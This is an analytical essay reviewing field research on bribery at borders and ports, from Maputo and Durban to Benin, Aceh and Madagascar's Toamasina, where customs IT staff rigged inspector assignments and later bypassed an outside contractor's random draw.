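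One obstacle to reform, according to Sequeira (2014) in *Doing business with corruption*, is that importers who gain from a bribe have little reason to complain. In Maputo, the importers who gained were local and had the most influence on their own government, while the firms with a grievance were in another country.

Sequeira and Djankov offer two possible reasons why customs officials charged bribes on transit cargo, when leaving it alone would have kept the business. An official who may be gone in six weeks has little reason to care about losing next year's cargo. Also, the same clearing agents handled transit and non-transit cargo, so charging different bribes for each might have drawn attention. The agents suggested the second reason, but the researchers could not test it.

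### Paying more than the bribe to avoid it

Firms whose goods were vulnerable to coercive bribes travelled an average of 319 km further to avoid Maputo. In areas where trucking to Maputo cost 57 percent less than trucking to Durban, 46 percent of firms still used Durban. About three-quarters of those firms were shipping perishable goods, and a similar share were shipping urgent ones.

Nelspruit is a South African city 171 km from Maputo and 992 km from Durban. Sending a 20-foot container through Durban cost a Nelspruit firm about $1,000 more than through Maputo, even after counting border fees. That difference is between three and four times the average bribe.

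Sequeira and Djankov write in one place that the detour to Durban cost three to four times the bribe on average, but in two others that it did so only in the most extreme case. In their 2010 paper, the figure is eight times. Their trucking prices suggest that "most extreme" is more accurate. A truck to Maputo cost about 12 cents per tonne-kilometre and a truck to Durban about 7 cents. For a firm 250 km from Maputo and 569 km from Durban, trucking a 27-tonne load costs $810 to Maputo and $1,075 to Durban. The extra 319 km therefore adds $265, almost the same as one average bribe.

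Sequeira and Djankov explain the remaining case, the firms in Nelspruit, by uncertainty about bribes, which varied much more in Maputo than in Durban. Customs bribes in Maputo averaged $344 with a standard deviation of $530, so a firm might pay nothing or well over $1,000. They calculate that when average costs through the two ports are equal, even a mild dislike of risk would make firms switch to Durban.

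Dislike of risk alone probably can't explain a $1,000 detour. A firm that would pay $725 more than the average bribe just to avoid that much variation in bribes would also, roughly speaking, refuse a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, which is very cautious for a company with annual sales in the millions. The detour would be more reasonable if bribe demands were occasionally enormous, or if a container of fruit could spoil while the agent argued.

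The relationship with the clearing agent may matter more. Most firms hired an agent directly, and 65 percent of those contracts were for a single shipment. A firm in Nelspruit that gets an urgent call from Maputo asking for $800 has to trust an agent it may never hire again. Going through Durban costs more, but the firm knows most of the bill in advance.

### Higher prices for everyone on the road

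Trucking companies had almost identical operating costs on the two routes but charged about 70 percent more per tonne-kilometre on the road to Maputo. Sequeira and Djankov link this to the diverted imports. More cargo went out through Maputo than came in, so trucks that delivered exports to the port often drove back empty, and exporters had to pay for both legs. Bribery therefore raised costs even for exporters who never dealt with a corrupt official.

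The researchers acknowledge that bribery is unlikely to explain the whole trucking premium. Durban received about two container ships a day, as many as Maputo received in a week. With fewer ships, Maputo would probably have had fewer return loads even if its customs service had been honest. The premium also makes the detour to Durban cheaper by comparison, so some firms may have avoided Maputo because other firms already did.

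The mean bribe at the land border was only about $14, or 5 percent of the mean at the port. By that stage customs had already set the bond, and the border post had so little parking that officials could not hold trucks for long.

### How far to trust the figures

The most important test compares shipments with and without an observer, and the two versions of the study report different results. The 2010 paper found no significant difference between them. The 2014 article found that agents reported 15 percent fewer bribes when an observer was present, and that the bribes were 0.4 standard deviations smaller.

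Either officials asked for less when a stranger was watching, or agents exaggerated when they were alone. The observers thought their presence had deterred officials. The drop was smaller for bribes to evade duty, where both sides gained and an official had less reason to feel embarrassed. But agents billed their clients for bribes, and an agent who padded the bills might have padded the records to match. If exaggeration explains the entire drop, the true rate in Maputo was about 45 percent instead of 53, still far above Durban's. Sequeira (2012), in *Advances in Measuring Corruption in the Field*, warns that the choice of method can strongly affect conclusions about corruption. Here it changes the estimated level of bribery more than the ranking of the ports.

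With only eight agents, one unusual agent could distort the results for a whole port. The researchers partly allow for this by comparing shipments that the same agent handled. The small number also limits what they could detect. They found no sign that officials colluded with one another, and in a sample of 94 Maputo shipments, fewer than 20 percent involved an official the agent often dealt with. At Toamasina, by contrast, Chalendard and colleagues found signs that people paid to choose their inspector. A study that relies on the people who pay bribes can miss arrangements higher up, such as a manager who takes a share.

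The comparison between the ports is the weakest part of the evidence. Maputo and Durban differ in their filing systems, staff rotation, ownership, storage rules, national politics and volume of transit cargo, any of which could account for some of the gap in bribery. Their cargo also differed. Goods without a standard price made up 75 percent of Maputo's shipments and 61 percent of Durban's. After adjusting for differences like this, Sequeira and Djankov still found that a shipment through Maputo was 19 percentage points more likely to involve a bribe than one through Durban. Cargo is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the comparison can't identify which feature of the ports does.

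Comparisons within each port are much stronger than comparisons between the two, because the officials, rules and buildings are the same. Bribes rose with the tariff in Maputo and with the storage bill in Durban. At both ports, gatekeepers asked for money where they could easily see what refusing would cost the importer.

### Both ports since the study

The tracking ended in 2008, and Mozambique has since changed the feature of Maputo that the researchers criticised most. *Investigating and tackling corruption in African ports*, a research summary from LSE, where Sequeira works, reports that she presented the findings to senior customs officials in September 2010. The government then accelerated work on an online filing system, which opened at Maputo in 2012. The summary gives no bribe figures after that date, so it does not show that the system reduced bribery. *Mozambique Overhauls Customs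 and Tax Codes for 2026* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the country also introduced new customs and tax procedure codes on 1 January 2026.

Cargo through Maputo has grown a great deal. Louw (2026) reports in *Africa's east coast ports in a battle for cargo* that the port handled a record 32 million tonnes in 2025 and now appeals to South African firms as an alternative to Durban. The company that runs the port expects more than 17 million tonnes in 2026, apparently counting only its own operations, and has spent $13.2 million on two new cranes (allAfrica, *Maputo Port Invests 13.2 Million Dollars in New Mobile Cranes*, 2026).

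The growth in Maputo's tonnage does not by itself show that importers have stopped fearing the port's customs officials. Louw gives other reasons for the growth, including Durban's continuing difficulties and improvements at the border crossing. The tonnage also includes exports, but the firms that made the detour were importers. Repeating the 2007 survey of firms would show more directly whether importers have stopped fearing the officials.

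Work began in August 2026 on a one-stop border post at Ressano Garcia, where trucks should clear both countries' checks in a single stop. Jornal Notícias' *FRONTEIRA DE PARAGEM ÚNICA* (2026) reports that the project aims to cut crossing times and make the port more competitive. Three days earlier, the same newspaper's *Funcionárias da migração detidas por corrupção* (2026) had reported the detention of three immigration officers at the crossing on suspicion of corruption.

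Two other Mozambican cases from 2026 involve customs officers, though neither happened at the port of Maputo. In June, police detained an officer in connection with 3.7 tonnes of fentanyl found in a private company's warehouses at an airport (Jornal Notícias, *Detido alfandegário suspeito de envolvimento no tráfico de 3,7 toneladas de drogas*, 2026). In September, they arrested another over an attempt to steal 800,000 litres of fuel that had arrived at Beira, further north. According to allAfrica's *Three Caught Red-Handed in Alleged Attempt to Steal 800,000 Liters of Fuel* (2026), the officer was to receive about $26,600, less than a third once the tankers were loaded and the rest when they reached their destination.

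That investigation grew out of a case in May, in which thieves allegedly used fraudulent transit permits to divert about 400,000 litres of diesel. Transit bonds exist to prevent this, so officials had real grounds for the suspicion they directed at honest South African importers. Arrests also rise when the police work harder, so they can't show whether bribery has become more or less common.

News from Durban in 2026 is mostly about smuggling and fraud rather than bribery. On 6 June customs officials there found about 90 kg of suspected cocaine hidden in two excavators from Brazil and called in the police. SAnews' *Multimillion rand drug bust at Durban Harbour* (2026) reported no arrests at that stage. Three days later officers seized another 30 bricks at the port (allAfrica, *SARS, DPCI Seizes 30 Bricks of Cocaine At the Port of Durban*, 2026). In July police arrested a Durban businessman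 over an alleged R37 million customs fraud involving cigarettes. He allegedly submitted false documents to the revenue service in 2021 (Patel, *Durban businessman arrested in R37m customs fraud over illicit cigarettes*, 2026). If the allegation is right, he tried to deceive customs rather than bribe it, which is still possible with online filing.

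## What sets the price of a bribe at a border?

Bribes at Maputo were more common on goods with high tariffs, but those goods may also attract bribes for other reasons. A change in the tariff itself gives a better test of the tariff's effect. *Corruption, Trade Costs, and Gains from Tariff Liberalization* (Sequeira 2016) measures how bribes responded when Mozambique cut its tariffs on many South African goods to zero in 2008.

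### When a tariff falls to zero

Mozambique signed a regional trade agreement in 1996 that required it to end duties on South African goods by 2015. Because the timetable was set in the 1990s, bribery in 2008 is unlikely to have influenced which products the government chose for tariff cuts. The largest cut came in 2007–2008, when the average tariff fell by five percentage points, or about 30 percent. Tariffs on the products in that round fell to zero, some from 20 percent, while other products kept their old rates. If bribes fell more for the products with tariff cuts than for the others, the cuts are the likely reason. This is a difference-in-differences comparison.

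Sequeira drew 15 clearing agents at random from the 117 in the region. Four worked at the land border with South Africa and the rest at the port of Maputo. They recorded every third shipment, as in the earlier study, and the analysis covers 1,084 shipments from 2007 to 2013.

| | 2007 | 2008 | 2011–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments with a bribe | 80% | 26% | 16% |
| Mean bribe per tonne (meticais, 2007 prices) | 2,164 | 280 | 494 |
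| Bribe as a share of the duty saved | 7% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Payments that went to customs officials | 97% | 84% | 72% |
| Most common reason | Evading duty, 61% | Congestion, 59% | Congestion, 38% |

The tariff cut explains only part of this fall, because bribes also became rarer on products whose tariff never changed. *Displacing Corruption* (Sequeira 2012), an early draft of the research, gives the raw figures. The share of shipments with a bribe fell from 55 to 11 percent for products in the cut and from 43 to 9 percent for the others. By this comparison, the tariff cut accounts for about 10 percentage points of the fall. The published article's estimate is about 30 points, after adjusting for the type of goods, the firm, the clearing agent and the terminal. Something else also reduced bribery in those years, but the comparison can't show what it was.

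The introduction to the 2016 article also reports that the cut reduced the amount of bribes by 20 percent, but the regression behind that figure shows a drop of about 20 percent for each percentage point of tariff removed. The regression also seems to include every shipment with no bribe, so much of the drop comes from importers who stopped paying. Among shipments that still involved a bribe, one estimate shows bribes shrinking by about 9 percent per point of tariff removed, and another shows almost no change. The evidence that the cut made bribes less common is much stronger than the evidence that it made them smaller.

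Trade records support the view that importers had been hiding goods. After the cut, the weight of affected goods that Mozambican importers declared rose by about 58 percent relative to other goods. South African exporters' records of the same trade showed no such rise, so most of the extra weight had probably been crossing the border before the cut.

### Why imports barely moved

Sequeira estimated that a 10 percent cut in the tariff rate raised imports by only about 1 percent. Studies that follow trade over time often find a response close to 10 percent to a cut of that size, and comparisons across countries or industries find 50 percent or more. A survey of 190 Mozambican firms in 2006 and 2010 also found no significant change in how much of their main input they bought abroad.

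Bribery offers a partial explanation. Clearing agents told Sequeira that, as a rule of thumb, a bribe let an importer declare half the true value or quantity. On the $50,000 container with a 20 percent tariff, an honest importer pays $10,000 in duty, while one who bribes pays $5,000 in duty and a bribe of about $350. Abolishing the tariff therefore saves the honest importer $10,000 and the other $5,350, so a 20-point cut in the official tariff lowers the bribing importer's cost by only 10.7 percent of the container's value.

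That is still a big saving, so bribery probably isn't the whole explanation. When Sequeira repeated the estimate with the tariff that importers actually paid, the response was between 24 percent larger and five times as large, depending on the method. But even five times a 1 percent response is only 5 percent. Firms may also have been slow to change suppliers, a possibility Sequeira raised in the 2012 draft.

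### Is the bribe 7 percent of the duty or 0.2 percent?

The 2016 article puts bribes at 7 percent of the duty saved, which supports the 6 percent in Sequeira and Djankov's working paper over the 0.2 percent in their 2014 article. The 0.2 percent already looked too low for a typical shipment. It is a share of the duty due rather than the duty saved, but that explains little of the gap. If a bribe halves the duty, 7 percent of the duty saved is 3.5 percent of the duty due.

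The estimate that the bribe was 7 percent of the duty saved is rough, because the agents did not record how much duty each client escaped. Sequeira instead applied a rule of thumb to all of them, that importers hid half the value of their goods. If they typically hid a quarter, the same bribe would be 14 percent of the duty saved.

### Did the bribery move elsewhere?

Officials who lose one source of bribes may look for another, which economists call displacement. The 2012 draft sets this out in a small model. An official sells evasion on a share *s* of goods worth *M* at a tariff *t*. The official's income is

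stM − cs² − F

where *c* reflects the risk of exposure, which rises as the official takes more bribes, and *F* is the fixed cost of reaching agreements with importers. The best choice is s = tM/2c, which leaves the official with (tM)²/4c − F. Halving the tariff therefore cuts the official's income, before the fixed cost, to a quarter. At a tariff of zero there is nothing left to sell.

An official switches to another kind of bribe, such as payment for overlooking a missing document, when it earns more after costs. Sequeira assumes that these alternatives have higher fixed costs. The tariff class shows an official roughly how much an importer would pay to evade duty, but the paperwork doesn't show how urgently the importer needs the container.

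Sequeira emphasizes displacement to different degrees in the draft and the published article. In the draft, she reports that customs officials' share of payments fell from 94 to 63 percent after the tariff cut. Other border officials took 19 percent. Clearing agents kept 13 percent by telling clients that officials were holding their cargo and billing them for a bribe nobody had asked for. The mean bribe fell from $253 in 2007 to $176 in 2008, but had risen to $246 by 2011. Sequeira suggests that slightly higher tariffs might have led to a less harmful pattern of bribery.

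The 2016 article still finds a shift towards coercive bribes. In a sample of 228 bribes, each percentage-point cut in the tariff made a bribe two to three points more likely to be coercive. But customs officials collected 46 percent as much in bribes after the cut as in 2007, and Sequeira concludes that displacement offset less than a tenth of the decline in corruption.

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at shares instead of totals. In the draft, bribes were paid on 53 percent of shipments in 2007 and 6 percent in 2011. (The published figure for 2007 is 80 percent, possibly because that article covers only goods imported into Mozambique.) People outside customs received about 6 percent of payments in 2007, or roughly 3 bribes per 100 shipments, and 37 percent in 2011, or roughly 2 per 100. Their share grew sixfold, but the number of bribes they took probably did not grow.

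In the draft's own data, the mean bribe on goods that kept a high tariff fell from $406 in 2007 to $173 in 2008. This is evidence against its claim that officials made up for lost income by charging more on those goods. The published conclusion seems better supported. An importer who used to pay $5,350 to clear the container and now pays a $300 coercive bribe is still far better off, though the treasury no longer collects any duty.

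### Benin: charging by vehicle and route

An importer at Maputo has to deal with whoever controls the port, but traders at a land border can often take another route. Bensassi and Jarreau (2019), in *Price discrimination in bribe payments*, studied whether having that choice changes what officials charge. They used a survey by Benin's national statistics institute, which listed 150 unofficial crossing points used by traders in January 2010 and 171 in September 2011. Interviewers questioned traders there for 7 days in the first round and 10 in the second, and recorded more than 13,000 crossings. Traders reported everything they paid on the journey without an official receipt, whether to police, soldiers or customs officers.

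About 80 percent of the traders had paid a bribe, and bribes averaged a little over 2 percent of the cargo's value. Bribes and official taxes together came to 3.1 percent at Benin's border with Nigeria, where the ordinary tariff averaged about 14 percent. They came to 3.6 percent at the borders with Togo, Niger and Burkina Faso, which share a customs union with Benin. The ordinary tariff there would have averaged about 15 percent, but it applied only to goods without proof of local origin.

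The price depended heavily on how the trader travelled. For similar cargo over a similar distance, a trader on a motorcycle paid about 65 percent less than one in a truck, and a trader on foot about 45 percent less. Trucks usually had one to three routes between markets, while motorcycles could have up to ten, so a motorcyclist asked for too much might take another route next time.

Bensassi and Jarreau found that traders who stayed on land paid about 40 percent less in bribes where others made the same journey by canoe. The estimate was less certain when they compared only similar products from the same market.

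Their direct test of competition between crossings is inconclusive. Bribes were about 8 percent lower for each additional crossing within 8 km. But traders may open new paths where officials charge a lot, so the researchers used rough terrain, which makes paths expensive to build, to isolate the effect of the number of crossings. That effect was too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. The comparison between vehicles is better evidence, though motorcyclists may also pay less because they have less money or because officials find them harder to stop.

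Officials charged more when they could see that a trader had more to lose. Doubling the weight of the cargo raised the bribe by about 47 percent, and doubling its price per kilo raised it by about 31 percent. Traders who dealt with wholesalers paid about 60 percent more than those who did not. Among traders on foot, men paid between 39 and 61 percent less than women with similar goods, perhaps because the women were easier to threaten. That result comes from only 498 people, and in the sample as a whole men and women paid about the same.

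Bribes also depended on legal restrictions. Nigeria removed some products from its list of banned imports in July 2011, two months before the second round of interviews. Comparing the same products over time, Bensassi and Jarreau found that a ban roughly tripled the bribe. (They describe the bribe as about twice as high, but their coefficient implies an increase of 197 percent.) Traders paid about 39 percent less in bribes on unprocessed local products, which could legally cross without duty or a certificate, than on similar cargo. But 72 percent of the traders carrying these products paid a bribe, compared with 75 percent for other goods. As in Mozambique, removing the legal barrier reduced bribery but did not end it.

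### Aceh: fewer checkpoints, higher prices at each

A truck driver on a road with 20 checkpoints has to pass all of them, so officers at different checkpoints compete for the same money. *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) measures what happens to bribes when some of the checkpoints are removed.

Between November 2005 and July 2006, observers posing as drivers' assistants rode on 304 truck journeys to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh. They recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. The payments totaled about $40 per trip on average, or 13 percent of the trip's cost, which was more than the driver and the assistant earned between them.

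At a typical checkpoint, the driver paid $0.55 to $1.10 in cash, or gave a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. Officers refused the first offer and bargained for more in 13 percent of cases. They mentioned a specific violation in 21 of more than 5,000 payments, so the payments were more like a toll than a price for overlooking an offence.

The government signed a peace agreement with Aceh's separatists in August 2005, and by January 2006 had withdrawn 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police stationed in the province. Both roads in the study continue into neighbouring North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody. Olken and Barron could therefore observe what officers in North Sumatra charged when trucks had fewer payments to make in Aceh.

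When the number of checkpoints on a route fell by 10 percent, the average payment at a North Sumatran checkpoint rose by between 5 and 8 percent. If officers along the whole route responded like this, removing half the checkpoints would raise the payment at each remaining one by 45 to 75 percent and cut the driver's total by only 12 to 27 percent. If one boss set the total, halving the checkpoints would double the payment at each remaining one and save the driver nothing. If each officer charged a fixed sum, the total would halve. The observed response falls between these two cases, as the theory of independent bribe-takers predicts.

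Checkpoints near the destination also received larger bribes than those near the start, presumably because a driver who has nearly arrived has more to lose by turning back. Officers charged more for newer trucks and valuable cargo. One weigh station sold coupons before the journey, which let drivers choose among several combinations of an advance fee and a later payment.

The study also suggests some caution about self-reported bribes. When Olken and Barron interviewed 12 drivers who had just finished a trip, the drivers said they had paid more than twice what observers had recorded on similar trips. Drivers received a fixed sum for expenses and kept what was left, so they had reason to exaggerate to their bosses. The Benin figures rely entirely on what traders said, and the Maputo figures mostly on the agents' own records.

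### Why bribes are so small beside the gain

At Maputo, an importer could save a dollar of duty with a bribe of about seven cents, even though the official had the power to refuse. The small size of bribes relative to the benefits they buy is called the Tullock paradox, after the economist Gordon Tullock. There are several possible explanations, and it is unclear from the evidence which matters most.

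Officials may accept small bribes because they face little risk. With the $36,000 stake from the earlier examples, an official who takes $300 must believe that the chance of losing that stake is below 1 percent. But low risk explains only why an official would accept a small bribe, not why the official doesn't ask for more.

Officials' weak bargaining power could explain that. If they got only the minimum they would accept, the bribe would be roughly a flat fee, whatever the duty. There are hints of this at Maputo. In the 2012 draft, the mean bribe for evading duty was $302 in 2007 and $382 in 2011, while the average shipment grew from $59,000 to $92,000. In the published figures, the bribe fell from 7 percent of the duty saved to less than 1 percent. By 2011, however, very few shipments in the sample paid a bribe to evade duty, so a handful of payments could account for the change.

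An importer may also have a cheaper way to cheat, such as deceiving an honest official with a false invoice. Suppose a false invoice saves $5,000 in duty and goes unnoticed 93 percent of the time, and the importer pays the full duty if an official notices. The invoice alone is worth $4,650 on average, so a bribe that guarantees the saving is worth only $350 more. A $350 bribe looks small next to the $5,000 saved, but it pays the official the full value of what they added. This explanation fits poorly with how common bribes were at Maputo. If false invoices worked that well, many importers would presumably have relied on them and paid no bribe.

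Competition between officials could have a similar effect, and the prices motorcyclists paid in Benin fit this explanation. It is less convincing at Maputo, where fewer than one in five tracked shipments involved an official the agent often dealt with, which doesn't suggest that agents were shopping around for the cheapest inspector.

Bribes may also be small because officers don't know what a cargo is worth. An officer at a roadside checkpoint has to guess, and may settle for a price that nearly every driver will pay. But a customs official has the declaration, the value and the tariff class, so this is a poor explanation for small bribes at a port.

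Officials may also keep bribes low so that importers have no reason to complain. An importer who pays $350 to save $5,000 gains too much to complain, while one who pays $4,500 might decide that the remaining $500 isn't worth the risk. The official can't enforce the deal in court, so a generous split helps keep the importer quiet and coming back.

The recorded bribe may be only part of the price. Bensassi and Jarreau mention that some large smugglers in Benin arrange payments in advance, which a trader at the crossing would not report. Most trucks in Aceh were also covered by monthly protection payments to a criminal organisation. Suppose an importer at Maputo cleared ten containers a month, paid $350 on each and also sent $10,000 a month to a senior official. The real price would be $1,350 per container, or 27 percent of the duty saved. A clearing agent who handled only the paperwork might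 never hear of the monthly payment, so it could be missing from the agents' records.

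## How does a customs office come under the control of those it inspects?

Unrecorded bribes can still leave traces in customs data. At Toamasina, Chalendard and colleagues looked for brokers whose declarations kept going to the same inspectors, even though the rules required inspectors to be assigned at random. They did not observe any payments, but they had records from January 2015 to November 2018 showing who handled each declaration, what the broker first declared and what the inspector changed.

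They released a draft in 2020, revised it for journal referees in 2021 and published it in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023. Several estimates changed between versions, and the estimate of the total tax loss changed the most.

### A small group that meets every day

Inspectors at Toamasina earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times Madagascar's income per person. They also received 5 to 20 percent of the fines they imposed, and the top performers could earn up to $1,000 more each quarter.

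Dishonest work carried little risk. In a 2017 nationwide survey of inspectors, only 6 percent said customs punished unethical behaviour, and only 23 percent believed their colleagues acted with integrity. In the deal condition, the job rent was large but the chance of losing it was close to zero. Nearly a third of the inspectors said businesses regularly threatened them.

In a typical half-year, the port had 16 inspectors and 46 brokers, and each broker filed about 173 declarations for some 33 importers. Many brokers had worked in customs or hired people who had, and inspectors and brokers socialised with each other in a small town. Customs could revoke a broker's licence, but it rarely suspended anyone. An inspector and a broker who made a deal would meet again within days, so each had good reason to keep it.

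### How to spot a rigged assignment

The software sends each new file to the inspector with the shortest queue, so fast inspectors get more files than slow ones. But an inspector who handles 10 percent of the port's declarations should still handle about 10 percent of each broker's. Chalendard and colleagues call any surplus over that share "excess interaction."

Suppose a broker files 160 declarations in half a year, and three of the port's inspectors handle these numbers:

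| Inspector | Share of all declarations at the port | Expected from this broker | Observed | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.25% | 10 | 34 | +15 points |
| B | 10% | 16 | 18 | +1 point |
| C | 5% | 8 | 3 | −3 points |

Inspector A's 24 extra files are hard to attribute to chance, which would give A more than 18 of this broker's declarations only about once in 180 tries. Inspector B's two extra files are insignificant.

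The real test also allowed for uncertainty about how fast each inspector worked. The researchers simulated 1,000 possible sets of inspector speeds and, for each set, randomly assigned every broker's declarations to inspectors 10,000 times. They flagged a broker-inspector pair only if its actual total was above the 99th percentile of the random assignments in at least 99 percent of the sets.

In an average half-year, 23 of 690 possible inspector-broker pairs failed this test. These pairs involved 10 of the 16 inspectors and 14 of the 45 brokers, and accounted for 10.3 percent of the 45,058 declarations filed before customs changed the system in November 2017. The draft used a different cut-off and put the share at 9.7 percent.

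The figure of about 10 percent could be too high or too low as a measure of tampering. In the example, inspector A would have received about 10 of the 34 declarations anyway, but the method flags all 34. If that is typical, roughly three in ten flagged declarations reached their inspector honestly. But the method misses any bribe paid to an inspector whom the computer chose correctly. It would also miss a completely captured office, where a manager set the bribes and every inspector took part, because brokers would have no reason to care who got the file.

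### What the favoured declarations had in common

About half of the flagged pairs' declarations carried a potential tax bill above $20,000, compared with a quarter of other declarations. When an inspector's excess share of a broker's files was 10 percentage points higher, the tax rate on those files was 3.1 percentage points higher on average, and their risk score was half a point higher on a nine-point scale. Their declared prices were also about 6 percent lower relative to what other importers declared for the same goods from the same country.

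An honest inspector should check files like these more closely, but the same 10-point increase went with clearance about 20 percent faster, or roughly four hours sooner. Inspectors also recorded fraud 2.8 percentage points less often, against an average rate of 8 percent, and made smaller corrections to the declared value. These comparisons control for the average behaviour of each inspector and each broker, so a lazy inspector or a careless broker would not be enough to explain the pattern.

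Importers paid an average of $11,423 in tax on each flagged declaration. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that they would have paid another $2,962, or 26 percent more, if inspectors had treated these declarations like ordinary ones. Total revenue would have been about 3 percent higher, or $2.3 million more every half-year. Their 2020 draft gave a similar loss per flagged declaration, 27 percent, but a larger total of 4.1 percent, while the version published in 2023 keeps the 3 percent. Both totals leave out any evasion that flagged and ordinary declarations had in common, so they measure only the revenue lost to this scheme, not to all corruption at the port.

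A few people accounted for most of the loss. In a typical half-year, one inspector was responsible for about a third of it, and two together for 55 percent. The five brokers with the largest losses accounted for over 70 percent but paid only 17 percent of the tax.

### Why the corrupt inspectors looked like the best ones

The flagged declarations brought in an average of $11,423 in tax, compared with $10,446 across all declarations, even though importers had undervalued them. For example, an honest inspector might clear containers that owe $5,000 each and collect all of it, while a corrupt colleague arranges to receive containers that owe $20,000 each and overlooks a quarter of the duty. The corrupt inspector would still collect $15,000 per container, three times as much as the honest one.

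A manager who ranked inspectors by tax collected would put some of the most corrupt near the top. Customs based its quarterly bonuses on clearance speed, fraud detection and revenue, and the corrupt scheme improved an inspector's record on two of the three. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* says this made the inspectors harder to catch.

The gap in tax collected between inspectors appears only when managers compare similar declarations. Among declarations with a potential tax bill above $20,000, inspectors with more flagged files collected substantially less than their colleagues.

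Inspectors who had served longer at the port were more likely to handle flagged declarations, which suggests that the scheme ran on personal relationships. Among the 20 inspectors who could be matched to their survey answers, those with more flagged files were happier in their jobs, though no happier with their pay, and much more likely to say they knew which firms were the most fraudulent.

### Who changed the assignments?

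The port manager's power to reassign declarations does little to explain how they reached favoured inspectors. Before the manager made any changes, 9.9 percent of declarations were already assigned to a favoured inspector, and afterwards 10.3 percent were. The manager's changes raised the share slightly, whereas random changes would have lowered it. But most of the tampering must have happened earlier, inside the computer system that the customs IT department ran.

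An outside auditor of the IT system also found that staff in Madagascar used the administrator account, which can override basic settings, several times a day, though it is normally needed only a few times a year. The auditor noticed "suspiciously long queues" outside the office of the head of IT, who would not normally deal with the public. One inspector complained of never getting "the good declarations". When the researchers showed the port manager their first results, the manager agreed that manipulation was common.

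The researchers infer that brokers bribed IT staff, the port manager or both, and shared the tax savings with the inspectors. They cannot tell from their data how the group divided the money or who started the scheme. Whoever controlled the assignments was in a strong position, because an IT official can sell pairings to every broker and inspector who wants one, while corrupt inspectors can sell leniency only on the files they receive.

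This fits the definition of capture better than a series of separate bribes would, because the buyers had lasting control over staff assignments. They captured only part of the office, however, as six of the 16 inspectors had no flagged pair in a typical half-year.

### Could the pairs be innocent?

Chance is the easiest explanation to reject. A simple 1 percent test would have flagged about seven of the 690 pairs by luck. The researchers used a stricter test, and it flagged 23. They also applied it to imports for which nobody had much reason to choose an inspector. They found no flagged declarations among tax-exempt imports, and 1 percent among those of trusted traders, whose goods inspectors did not check.

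Regular timetables could also produce frequent pairings, for example if a broker files on Mondays and an inspector works mostly then. A second model, which accounted for the day of the week, flagged 10.1 percent of declarations, almost the same share as the first.

Specialisation would be a more plausible innocent explanation. An inspector who knows textiles might often see the same textile broker and clear the goods quickly, although officially all the inspectors at Toamasina handled the same goods. IT staff might also have sent clothing to whichever inspector knew least about it, without that inspector's knowledge. To test both ideas, Chalendard and colleagues compared how the same inspector treated the same narrow type of product when different brokers declared it. Favoured brokers still declared lower prices, and the inspector still corrected them less. The evidence on lost tax is weaker.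 The draft found a clear link at the level of individual products, but in the revised version the link is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Familiarity might make leniency reasonable, since an inspector who has checked a hundred honest declarations from one broker has grounds to check the next one less carefully. When the researchers accounted for how many files each inspector and broker had shared in the previous six months, the results for speed and recorded fraud barely changed. The tax loss linked to a 10-point excess share fell from 3.9 to 3.2 percent, and the estimate became less certain. Familiarity also does not explain why the riskiest files went to the most familiar inspector.

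The researchers ruled out overwork and late-night filing in similar ways. They had less success separating the role of brokers from that of the importers they represented. For about 10,000 declarations by large importers, they could measure importer-inspector pairs as well as broker-inspector pairs. In that sample, the tax loss linked to the broker shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero, though the favoured declarations still cleared much faster. Importers may have mattered more than the paper's emphasis on brokers suggests.

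### An outside firm takes over the draw

Customs then provided the best test of the innocent explanations. After seeing early results, the director general started internal audits. Customs punished some inspectors, pushed others towards early retirement and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017 it put GasyNet, the private contractor that already scored declarations for risk, in charge of assigning inspectors. GasyNet used its own software to choose them at random.

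The share of declarations in flagged pairs had been rising, then immediately fell almost to zero. The drop is hard to explain by specialisation or familiarity, because the brokers, inspectors and goods were largely the same as before. Tax collected per declaration also rose in the first few months.

After about four months, the favoured pairs of brokers and inspectors came back. Whenever a broker filed a declaration, the customs system automatically notified GasyNet, which then drew an inspector. Customs IT staff found a way to switch off these notices temporarily. GasyNet never learned of declarations filed during those periods, so someone inside customs chose the inspector instead. The researchers think the IT staff agreed on the times with brokers in advance.

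Over the year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2 percent, bypassed GasyNet in this way. Only 36 percent belonged to flagged pairs. Many of the others probably came from brokers who happened to file while the notice was off. A broker's withheld declarations tended to go to the same inspectors who had handled that broker's declarations too often before the reform, so the old partnerships had survived the audits, the punishments and the suspension.

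The withheld declarations carried tax rates 8.8 percentage points higher than the rest, and their declared prices were about 20 percent lower relative to the usual price. Inspectors were most lenient when a withheld file reached a favoured partner. Among the declarations that GasyNet assigned, a few pairs met often by chance, but their files were no riskier and the inspectors gave them no special treatment. This suggests that familiarity alone did not make inspectors lenient.

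Chalendard and colleagues warn that the reform was not a controlled experiment. Customs punished people and changed the assignment system at about the same time, so either could have caused the first drop in tampering. The return of the favoured pairs is more informative, because it happened almost entirely through the files that GasyNet never saw.

The two versions of the study differ on whether the reform saved money overall. In the revised version, each withheld declaration that reached a favoured inspector should have yielded another $11,223, or 130 percent more than it did. The loss across the port was 2.6 percent of revenue, slightly below the 3 percent before the reform. The draft's estimates were 121 percent for those declarations and 5.1 percent for the port, which would mean the scheme cost more after the reform than before. Both yearly figures for the port include the first four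 months, when there was little tampering. If trade was spread evenly over the year, the revised estimate implies a loss of about 4 percent in the other eight months.

### Whoever controls the list controls the draw

GasyNet assigned declarations at random, and nobody seems to have tampered with the draw. But the IT staff could get around it by choosing which declarations went into it. Random assignment protects a customs office only if the people it is meant to constrain cannot choose which declarations are assigned.

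GasyNet could identify every declaration it had never received by comparing its own list each day with a separate list customs kept of cleared declarations. Although this information existed from the start, the manipulation came to light only in November 2018, about eight months after it began. Customs eventually stopped it with better IT infrastructure.

A corrupt IT department might have altered that list too, but it would have had more trouble altering the container terminal's own weight records. An outside checker is therefore safer if it gets its cargo list from someone other than the office it is checking. Outside checkers can also take bribes, as the record of private inspection companies shows.

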